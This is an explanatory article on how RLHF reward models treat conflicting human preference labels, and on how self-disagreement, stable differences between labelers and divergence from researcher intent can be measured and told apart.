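# Kinds of disagreement in human feedback: labelers who contradict themselves, each other, or the researchers' intent

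## What does a reward model take a preference label to mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on human judgments of their outputs. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward, then trains a model to score well on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose.

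Preference labels often conflict. A labeler may answer the same question differently on two days, two labelers may want different things, or labelers may apply a standard the researchers didn't intend. These problems need different remedies, but the usual way of training a reward model treats them all the same.

### From two responses to a trained model

A labeler is a person who judges model outputs for training data. Usually, the labeler sees a prompt and two responses, and records which response is better. That record is a preference label, and it sometimes includes how strong the preference is.

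In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed these steps at OpenAI to train models that summarize Reddit posts. The prompt was a post, and the two responses were summaries of it by several versions of the model or by the person who wrote the post. Labelers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

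The team then trained a reward model, which gives each response a score. Theirs was a language model with one extra layer on top, so that it read a post and a summary and put out a single number. In the last step another language model, the policy, wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. The quantity it maximized was

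R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the policy's probability of writing y, and π₀ is the probability under the model that training started from. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from that starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores for such text mean little.

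The labelers' preferences affect the policy only through r, so the policy's behavior depends heavily on how r is learned from their labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard answer goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, states the assumption behind it: each response has a hidden strength, and the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

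P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives A an even chance, a gap of 1 gives it about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so a score has no meaning by itself.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. For each label, the training loss is

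loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the procedure minimizes its average over the dataset. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead of B by 2. A label for A then costs 0.13, and a label for B costs 2.13. The formula has no place for who gave the label, or when, or how sure they were. Even in the summarization study, whose labelers had recorded their confidence, the loss used only the identity of the winner.

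Now let ten labels come in on one comparison, seven for A and three for B. Write d for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The total loss is −7 log σ(d) − 3 log σ(−d), and its slope is zero where

7 · (1 − σ(d)) = 3 · σ(d)

so σ(d) = 0.7, and d = ln(7/3), about 0.85. The fit settles on the gap at which the model predicts exactly the observed split. A five-to-five split gives a gap of zero. If all ten labels go to A, no finite gap is best: the loss keeps falling as d grows, and something outside the formula has to stop it, such as the common practice of going through the data only once. At no point does the calculation ask why three labels went to B.

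In practice, few comparisons get ten labels. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, because they preferred more comparisons to more labels on each. In a dataset like that, labels almost never contradict each other on the same comparison, but they still conflict across similar ones. If labelers prefer the complete summary to the short one on seven posts out of ten, and nothing else about the posts helps the reward model predict which posts those are, the fitted reward gap between complete and short summaries is still about 0.85.

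*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study that did much to establish the present method, allowed for careless answers. People compared short video clips of an agent's behavior, and the study assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%. On the ten labels above, this raises the fitted gap from 0.85 to about 0.96, because the model now treats part of the dissent as random error. But it makes the same allowance for every label, so it treats a considered minority opinion the same way as a misplaced click.

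The last training step can greatly amplify a gap of d = 0.85. The policy that exactly maximizes R multiplies the starting odds of writing A over B by exp(d/β). With β = 1, a policy that began with even odds would end up writing A seven times for every three times it wrote B, matching the split in the labels. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs, which makes the multiplier about 23 million. Real training stops well short of the exact maximum, but a 70% majority among the labels can still lead the model to write A almost every time.

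### Three kinds of conflict over one pair of summaries

One post in the Reddit data comes from a twenty-year-old man who has his first proper date the next day. He is nervous. The two of them will cycle half an hour to the beach, the weather is too poor for swimming, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do. Suppose the labelers see these two summaries:

- **A (complete):** "First proper date tomorrow and I'm nervous. We're cycling to the beach, but it's too cold to swim. What should I bring, and what could we do there?"
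- **B (short):** "Beach date tomorrow. Any tips?"

Seven labels go to A and three to B, and both choices are defensible. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. Differences in length explained about a third of their largest feedback-trained model's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human summaries.

**Self-disagreement** occurs when a labeler gives conflicting labels to the same comparison on different occasions. All ten labels might come from one person who judged the pair on ten different days and chose A except on three days when they were in a hurry. The three labels for B would then not be evidence that anyone has a stable preference for short summaries.

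In the three-way division, **inter-labeler disagreement** means a stable difference of opinion between labelers about the same comparison. For example, seven labelers may prefer the details and three only the gist, and all ten would answer the same way next month. Conflicting labels alone don't establish such a difference, because labelers who waver also conflict with each other. Two labelers who each pick A at random 70% of the time will give different labels 42% of the time, even though their opinions don't differ.

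**Divergence from researcher intent** occurs when labelers apply a different standard from the one the researchers intended. The instructions for the Reddit task listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with the essence of the post first and concision fifth. The intended label is the one the researchers would give after carefully applying their own standard, and by that list it is presumably A. Three labelers who thought their job was to pick the shortest acceptable summary would choose B every time. If all ten had understood the job that way, they would have agreed unanimously on a label the researchers didn't intend.

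*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case with the word "helpful", which one labeler may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A labeler who sticks to one of these readings will look perfectly reliable on a repeat test.

A different opinion is not always clearly distinct from a different standard. The same Reddit instructions included a warning that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality off against another. So a labeler who prefers B may have misunderstood the task or may be using the discretion the instructions allowed. Which is true depends on how much the researchers meant to specify.

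The three kinds of disagreement follow three measurements that researchers already use. Researchers can check a labeler's consistency with repeat items, which are comparisons they show to the same person again later. They can compare labelers with each other on a shared pool, a set of comparisons that goes to several people; in the summarization study it made up 10–20% of each labeler's questions. And they can label some comparisons themselves and see which labelers agree with them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a mismatch of this last kind "researcher-labeler disagreement".

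The division doesn't seem to originate with any single author in the RLHF literature, and the comparisons come from older fields. In content analysis, where social scientists sort texts into categories by written rules, Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* calls the corresponding measures stability, replicability and accuracy. Krippendorff points out that they overlap. Inconsistency within individuals and differences between them both reduce replicability. Both also reduce accuracy, as does any bias the group shares. A poor score on one measure therefore doesn't identify the cause.

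*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which includes lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from labelers' beliefs and experience. This is a useful first distinction, but it groups inattention with unclear guidelines. Collecting more labels will average out mistakes from inattention, but not those caused by unclear guidelines.

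### What an agreement rate measures

The simplest measure in any of these cases is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two labels match. In the Reddit training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% agreement, so 72% is only 22 percentage points above chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

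κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both options are equally common, 72% raw agreement gives (0.72 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.44. In other words, the labelers covered 44% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement.

The correction matters most when comparing studies that use different formats. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's earlier work on the same problem, people chose the best of four responses, and the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Guessing among four options yields only 25% agreement, so the correction turns 60% into 0.47. This is slightly above the two-way figure, although the raw 60% is well below 72%.

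Kappa can mislead too, because Pₑ depends on how often each labeler uses each option. Suppose two labelers both pick the longer summary 80% of the time. If the analyst codes the options as "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and the same 72% raw agreement now gives a kappa of only 0.125. If the analyst codes them as "left" and "right", with positions assigned at random, chance agreement goes back to 50% and kappa to 0.44. The labels are the same, but the first coding treats a shared taste for length as coincidence and the second treats it as agreement. Readers can't tell from kappa alone which coding the analyst used.

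### Random error around one shared reward

Casper and colleagues spell out, and then criticize, the standard method's assumption that there is a human whose desires are consistent with some reward function, and that each piece of feedback depends on that human, the example and random noise. Under this assumption, hundreds of labelers are modeled as one person who makes random errors. If most labels favor A, a label for B is treated as an error that will average out as more labels are collected.

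Some of the evidence fits this assumption well. Suppose every labeler and every researcher picks the truly better summary with the same probability q, independently of the others. A labeler and a researcher would then agree 72% of the time if q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72, which makes q about 0.83. A majority vote of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher's label 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

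However, a quite different explanation predicts the same numbers. If nobody ever slips, but 83% of people hold one firm opinion on each comparison and 17% hold the other, then drawing labelers and researchers at random from that population again gives rates of 72% and 78%. The majority vote improves under both explanations, but under the second it improves only at identifying what most people think.

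Ghafouri and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat variation in labels as random error when labelers share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views, and can record those views accurately in the task. They think many RLHF comparisons meet these conditions, particularly when one response is plainly better, but doubt that judgments about values do. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of conflicting labels in preference datasets, goes further and attributes most of the conflicts to causes other than simple noise, such as underspecified tasks and differences over response style. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), datasets for preference learning still routinely merge several people's labels into one.

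*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns expert ratings of AI responses on mental health, warns that averaging can produce labels that match no rater's actual judgment. In the beach date example, if seven labelers clearly want A and three clearly want B, the merged result, a mild preference of 0.85 for A, describes none of them.

An even split in the labels can come from indifference or from strong disagreement, and the reward model fits both the same way. Ten labelers who see no difference between two summaries and guess will tend to split five to five, so the fitted gap in reward is zero. The gap is also zero when five labelers insist on the complete summary and five insist on the short one. Because the reward model scores both pairs as ties, training on those scores doesn't push the policy toward either summary in either pair.

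## How can the three kinds of disagreement be told apart?

Asking labelers the same questions a second time can show whether an even split comes from indifference or from firm disagreement. People who guessed the first time will change their answers about half the time, while people with firm opinions will mostly repeat theirs. Researchers therefore need to measure how often labelers agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. To detect divergence from their own intent, researchers also need to measure how often labelers agree with the researchers' own labels.

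### Agreement with oneself and with others

For a single comparison, let pₖ be the probability that labeler k chooses A each time they see it. A labeler with p = 1 always chooses A, and a labeler with p = 0.5 is guessing. If labeler k answers twice, with the same pₖ both times and without the first answer affecting the second, the two answers match with probability pₖ² + (1 − pₖ)², the chance of choosing A twice plus the chance of choosing B twice.

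Write m for the average of p over all labelers and Var(p) for its variance, the average squared distance of the labelers' leanings from m. The average of p² is m² + Var(p), and the average of (1 − p)² is (1 − m)² + Var(p). Therefore

self-agreement = m² + (1 − m)² + 2 · Var(p)

Now pick two different labelers at random. Each chooses A with probability m, so

agreement between labelers = m² + (1 − m)²

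and the gap between the two rates is 2 · Var(p). It is zero when all labelers have the same leaning, however much they waver. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them always choose A and half always choose B.

The seven-to-three split over the beach date could reflect inconsistent labelers or stable differences of opinion. If every labeler chooses the complete summary 70% of the time, agreement between labelers and self-agreement are both 58%. If 70% of labelers always choose it and 30% never do, agreement between labelers is still 58%, but self-agreement is 100%. That 42-point gap comes entirely from stable differences of opinion.

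Most real comparisons presumably fall in between. Suppose half the labelers choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. On average, labelers then agree with themselves 70% of the time and with each other 52% of the time. Two labelers therefore conflict 48% of the time. Wavering alone would produce 30 of those 48 points, and the other 18 come from the difference in leanings. The same subtraction works for averages over many comparisons, as long as both rates are measured on the same comparisons.

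If m is the expected share of labels that are A, the expected agreement with intent is m when A is the intended label and 1 − m when B is. Swapping A and B doesn't change how often labelers agree with themselves or with each other, so repeated checks among labelers cannot show which answer the researchers meant.

Three extreme cases show why all three measurements are necessary. In each one, A is the intended label.

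| Case | Self-agreement | Agreement between labelers | Agreement with intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone always chooses B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only repeat items distinguish the guessers from the two firm camps. When everyone chooses B, the labels look ideal by both usual quality checks. Collecting more of them makes matters worse, because it increases confidence about what labelers choose without showing whether they understood the task. After 30 unanimous labels for B, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of labels in that population would go to A, and after 300 labels, fewer than 1%.

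Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeat items in a similar way to evaluate classifiers of toxic comments and misinformation. They define a labeler's primary label as the one the person would give most often if they labeled the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the chance that any one answer departs from it. Two answers conflict when exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-disagreement is r = 2f − 2f², and solving for f gives

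f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On a popular dataset of toxic comments, they estimated f at 0.122, which means labelers contradict themselves about 21% of the time. With two options, the share of people whose primary label is A is (v − f)/(1 − 2f), where v is the share of votes for A. If 70% of votes are for A, that share is 76% when f is 0.122 and 100% when f is 0.3.

This correction estimates how many people lean each way, while the variance also reflects how strongly they lean. Suppose half the labelers choose A 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. The correction gives an even split, but labelers agree with themselves only two percentage points more often than with each other, because they are close to guessing. The variance seems more useful for reward learning, since it would be odd to treat people with a 60% leaning as a group whose wishes the model must respect.

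### Collecting the data

A research team can get all three measurements from one random sample of comparisons. It sends each comparison to at least two labelers, shows it to the same labelers again some weeks later, and also labels each one itself. Using the same comparisons throughout matters because if the repeated comparisons are easier than those shared between labelers, self-agreement will exceed agreement between labelers even when nobody's opinion differs.

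The repeat should also swap the positions of the two responses. A labeler who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict themselves every time if it is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which people rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. Repeat pairs appeared in reversed order after a substantial delay, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between people was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure read much like kappa, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. People seem to have had settled but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" covers. However, agreement within one point on a five-point scale is a lenient test and alpha is a strict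 one, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 400 comparisons, an eight-point gap between self-agreement (80%) and agreement between labelers (72%) has a margin of error of about six points. Two labelers each judging 400 comparisons twice produce 1,600 labels, about 2.5% of the size of the Reddit summarization dataset. Smaller checks are much less precise. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports self-agreement from five repeated questions, so a single changed answer moves any one labeler's rate by 20 points.

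Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most widely used RLHF datasets contain no repeat items at all, because the same person rarely sees the same output twice. Researchers who work with such data have looked for substitutes:

- **Strength of preference.** *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines whether strong preferences from some labelers predict the choice of another labeler whose vote the analysis holds back. In HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, the results support using strength as a signal. But a strong preference may mean that one response is much better or that the judgment involves little noise, and the strength label doesn't distinguish them.
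- **Permission to give several answers.** In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose more than one label. They chose just one in 83% of responses, which the study takes as a sign that much of the variation lies between individuals. That may be right, but someone can choose a single label confidently today and a different one next month.
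- **Patterns across labelers.** Gordon and colleagues also estimated f without repeats, by predicting each person's labels from those of people with similar records. The estimate was 0.163, compared with 0.122 from repeat items. They note that the method does badly with a person whose stable views match no group.
- **Background of the labelers.** *NUTMEG* (2025) uses demographic information to separate noise from real differences between groups. It has the same weakness with individuals: a settled opinion that is unusual within someone's group can pass for a mistake.

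### What can distort the measurements

The derivation assumes that labelers judge a repeated item afresh. If they remember their earlier answer and want to look consistent, self-agreement rises and labelers who are unsure appear to hold firm opinions. Suppose everyone guesses, but 30% of the time they recall their earlier answer and repeat it. Self-agreement becomes 65% instead of 50%, and the 15-point gap suggests differences of opinion that don't exist. Longer delays and many other comparisons in between reduce the problem.

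Longer delays also give standards more time to change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Drift lowers self-agreement, so it hides stable differences between labelers rather than creating false ones. In an extreme case, everyone prefers complete summaries in March and short ones in April. Labelers who judge a pair in the same month always agree, but each contradicts their own earlier answer, so the gap is negative. That is impossible if leanings stay fixed, so a clearly negative gap is a sign that something has shifted. Milder drift produces more switches in one direction, such as from the complete summary to the short one, whereas random wavering produces about as many in each direction.

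The researchers' own labels contain errors too. If every labeler gives the intended label and the researchers slip on 15% of comparisons, measured agreement with intent is 85%, and the missing 15 points look like labeler error. If every labeler gives the wrong answer, the same slips raise measured agreement from 0 to 15%. Random slips pull the figure toward 50%. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which even expert moderators of one Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Researchers can reduce the error by labeling independently, comparing answers and settling conflicts by their written standard. This doesn't help if researchers and labelers share a weakness, such as trusting fluent text, because they'll agree on the wrong answer.

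### Relabeling one dataset in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came closer than most to collecting this kind of data. They drew 720 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 labelers, all from a graduate computer science course, used two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither, with a strength from 0 to 2. Each comparison went to two labelers, who judged it in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The researchers asked them about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

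The formats produced similar levels of agreement. Two labelers made exactly the same choice 59% of the time (kappa 0.40) when comparing responses directly, and 54% of the time (kappa 0.38) when the choice was inferred from their ratings. These results therefore don't support the common belief that comparisons are easier to label than ratings.

A single labeler's choices in the two formats matched 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50, so people agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other. This small gap doesn't establish that they had few stable differences of opinion, because each labeler's own two answers came from different formats, while the answers compared between labelers came from the same one. The right benchmark would be how often one person's ratings match another person's direct choices. If that rate is well below 60%, stable differences are larger than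 they look.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether the same comparisons produced disagreement in both formats. They called an item ambiguous when its two labels were at least three points apart, and found that 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the direct comparisons were ambiguous. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task.

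The overlap is low, but it is above the 0.11 or so expected from unrelated sets of those sizes, so some items remain ambiguous across formats. If labelers waver, two labels per item will mark a somewhat different set as ambiguous each time, even when the format stays the same. The study lacks a second round in the same format, which would be needed to show how much of the change comes from the format and how much from ordinary self-disagreement.

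They also computed alpha for the comparisons with sharply opposed direct choices, using those two choices and the two inferred from the ratings. It came to −0.19, where a negative value means less agreement than chance. Alpha would have been about −0.33 if both people had kept to their opposed choices, about 0 if their ratings had implied the same winner, and roughly −0.19 if their ratings had been unrelated to their earlier choices. So these conflicts can't all have been between settled opinions, although a mixture of lasting and resolved conflicts could average out to the same figure.

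In the study's third condition, language models of up to eight billion parameters did the labeling. One method counted the response to which a model assigned the higher probability as its preference. Pairs of models agreed strongly, with kappas mostly above 0.8, but the items they disagreed about were almost never the ones that divided people (the overlap was below 0.07). Disagreement between small models like these is therefore a poor predictor of which comparisons people will dispute.

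### Disputes that discussion can settle

Researchers can also let labelers argue and see which disagreements remain. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) did this with 316 online workers in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. In one task, workers decided whether short Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using reviews that had split earlier labelers three to two. In the other, they applied official definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

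Workers first labeled ten texts alone. The system then formed groups of three with one dissenter each. Each group discussed its case in writing over two rounds, and then each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Members also chose from a list of reasons for the disagreement. Some people dropped out, leaving 308 usable groups, about a third of them with just two members.

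Discussion was less likely to end in agreement when members considered the case subjective, the definition fuzzy or the evidence contradictory. In the study's statistical model, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower when everyone in a group called the case subjective than when nobody did, and about 77% lower when everyone called the definition fuzzy. It is unclear which caused which, because members gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to convince each other may well decide that the matter was subjective all along.

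The results on accuracy are easier to interpret, because 25 of the sentences had known correct answers. Workers who discussed a case became more accurate. Workers who only reconsidered their answers didn't detectably improve, and neither did workers who also saw how others had voted. If most errors had been careless, reconsidering should have fixed many of them. But these two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

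Workers on the sentence task were instructed not to fill in missing information, so anyone who did was applying a different standard from the one the researchers intended. Before the discussion, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement. When groups blamed missing context and reached agreement, they were more likely to agree on the correct answer. Workers commented that they had settled cases by going back to the definition.

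Discussion thus seems to work when a written rule already determines the answer and someone has overlooked it. It can't supply a rule that the researchers never wrote, and it can't start unless someone dissents, so it would miss a misreading that everyone shares. These were classification tasks, and nobody seems to have established whether the same holds for preference labels, where the rules usually leave more to the labeler's judgment. Chen and Zhang (2023) use discussion more selectively. They score each item separately for ambiguity and for disagreement, then collect more context for the ambiguous items and discuss the disputed ones. These discussions also produce new guidelines.

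### Causes and measurements

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, sorts disagreement by its cause into data, task and annotator factors ("annotator" is the survey's word for labeler). Data factors include ambiguous language and missing context. Task factors include unclear instructions, the rating scale, the interface and working conditions. Annotator factors include personal values, group background and inconsistent behavior. The survey also marks which sources produce systematic variation and which produce random variation.

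These causes don't correspond one-to-one with the three measurements. Suppose the young man's post didn't say how he and his date were getting to the beach, and one summary guessed. That's a data factor, but it could affect the measurements in different ways. A labeler might judge the guess differently each time, which lowers self-agreement. Two labelers might have fixed but opposite views on whether summaries may guess, which widens the gap between self-agreement and agreement with each other. Or all labelers might accept the guess while the researchers wanted summaries to stick to the text, which lowers only agreement with intent. Xu and Jurgens stress that sources of disagreement interact, for example when people from different backgrounds interpret an ambiguous phrase differently.

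A list of causes is more useful for deciding what to repair, while the measurements are more useful for finding out how much repair is needed and what kind. This also applies to finer lists, such as the ten causes in *Diverging Preferences* or the four types of response that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish. But a scheme that starts from conflicting labels misses cases where all the labelers misread the instructions in the same way, because their labels don't conflict.

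### When labelers consistently use another standard

The hardest mixed case is a labeler who reliably applies a standard the researchers didn't intend. If 30% of labelers always choose the short summary because they think brevity is the point of the task, self-agreement is 100%, agreement between labelers is 58% and agreement with intent is 70%. The figures are the same if those 30% understood the task but prefer short summaries. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because differences in values may call for personalized models, while differences in interpretation call for better instructions.

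Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking at many judgments from each labeler. One technique they suggest is differential item functioning, which comes from educational testing. An analyst looks for groups of people who agree on most items but disagree on items with a particular feature. For example, labelers who agree about everything except pairs that differ in length are probably weighing length differently. The technique shows where labelers differ but not why, so Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing them about how they understood the criteria.

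Researchers can go further with an experiment in which they restate the criterion ("coverage matters more than brevity") for a random half of the labelers and ask everyone to label the same pairs again. The other half shows how many answers would have changed anyway. If dissenters switch to the complete summary mainly in the group that got the clarification, the instructions were at least part of the problem. The switch doesn't prove that they had misread anything, since they may still prefer the short summary and be deferring to the people who pay them. Researchers can record both judgments by asking separately which summary fits the instructions better and which one the labeler would rather read.

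## Why do labelers contradict themselves, and what should be done with the contradictions?

People change their answers even when nobody has clarified the instructions, and few studies of preference labels have measured how often. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examined whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Participants saw a question from their own ChatGPT history with two answers, only one of which used details about them. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

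Labelers who judged the same pair of answers twice preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called an answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it only slightly better. If all preferences were equally strong, 68% would mean that labelers chose the answer they usually preferred 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That is a lot of inconsistency for people judging answers to their own questions, particularly since the researchers had looked for pairs that differed substantially.

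The sample is small, though. The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points if the 75 comparisons are independent, and probably more because they came from only ten people. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so it could easily be chance. Labelers picked a winner in all 75 first answers, so some of the 24 changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the opposite choice. If ties were possible on the repeat, pure guessing would produce less than 50% agreement.

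### More repeats, on a harder question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more repeated judgments, though about medical ethics rather than AI outputs. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, online participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features randomized. In the second of two experiments, 82 people saw each of these comparisons up to 20 times.

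On three comparisons that nearly everyone answered the same way, people gave their own more frequent answer about 99% of the time. On three contested ones, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 68.0%, because this measure gives even someone who guesses at random 20 times a score of about 59%. Converting the figures to the chance that two answers from the same person match gives roughly 80% to 83% for the contested comparisons.

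In one contested comparison, 52.9% of answers favored one patient and 47.1% favored the other. Two different people would therefore agree about 50% of the time, while one person agreed with themselves about 81% of the time. By subtraction, wavering accounts for about 19 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement between people, and lasting differences of opinion account for the other 31. A reward model would score the two patients as nearly tied, although many participants had a firm view.

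How often labelers contradict themselves varies by task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for instance, repeat ratings of similarity barely changed. People change their answers more often when the choice is hard, so a dataset's rate of self-disagreement depends partly on how many hard choices it contains.

### Conflicting ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on 100-point scales. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

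Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, and in the other 71 the labeler may have liked one response more than the other.

The PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and in each of the other four they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the labeler rated the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as a careful labeler should. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test of consistency, and on these a labeler's two ratings differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

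The clearest contradictions are 44 PRISM cases in which one person rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted them into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the labeler has no real preference | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
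| Constructed preference: the labeler forms a view on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the labeler misreads or misuses the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labelers |
| Genuine preference that hasn't settled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

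The researchers selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so someone who gave "Hello" the same rating twice doesn't appear in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that 57% of all PRISM ratings, let alone of all preference labels, are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this.

The sorting also relied heavily on the topic. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and the researchers thought nobody could about greetings. It is unsurprising, then, that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But a labeler could rate "Hello" 100 because nothing is wrong with it and 50 because it is unremarkable, which would make it a constructed preference. The labeler might also have been comparing it with whatever they had just read. The researchers concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed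 preference can produce identical ratings.

### Causes of self-disagreement

Labelers most commonly contradict themselves when the choice is close. In the kidney study, people were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult or took longer to answer. They averaged 7.5 to 7.8 seconds on the clear comparisons and 8.8 to 9.8 on the contested ones. This kind of inconsistency isn't a defect in the data, because if a labeler sees little difference between two summaries, the reward gap between the summaries should be small, and answers that vary from day to day will keep it small.

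Inattention also explains some of the contradictions, but not all of them. The kidney participants had approval ratings of at least 98% from earlier work, and Boerstler and colleagues excluded any session with a failed attention check. In the second experiment, a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. If careless clicks had caused most of the contradictions, people would presumably have contradicted themselves on the clear comparisons as well, but they departed from their usual answer only about 1% of the time on those, compared with 12% to 14% on the contested ones.

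Other datasets contain more obvious lapses. In one case in PRISM, two responses only repeated the user's words, yet labelers scored them 47 and 91. Researchers can catch some of these lapses by including pairs of identical responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did, because a labeler who reports a large difference between identical texts hasn't read them.

Some people answer without having an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in 1964, after finding that survey respondents' earlier answers on several policy issues barely predicted their later answers to the same questions. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of a non-attitude to this work. A respondent with a non-attitude has no opinion to report but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues don't think all preference labeling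 resembles Converse's surveys, since two concrete responses are easier to judge than an abstract policy. They worry more about questions such as whether a response is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

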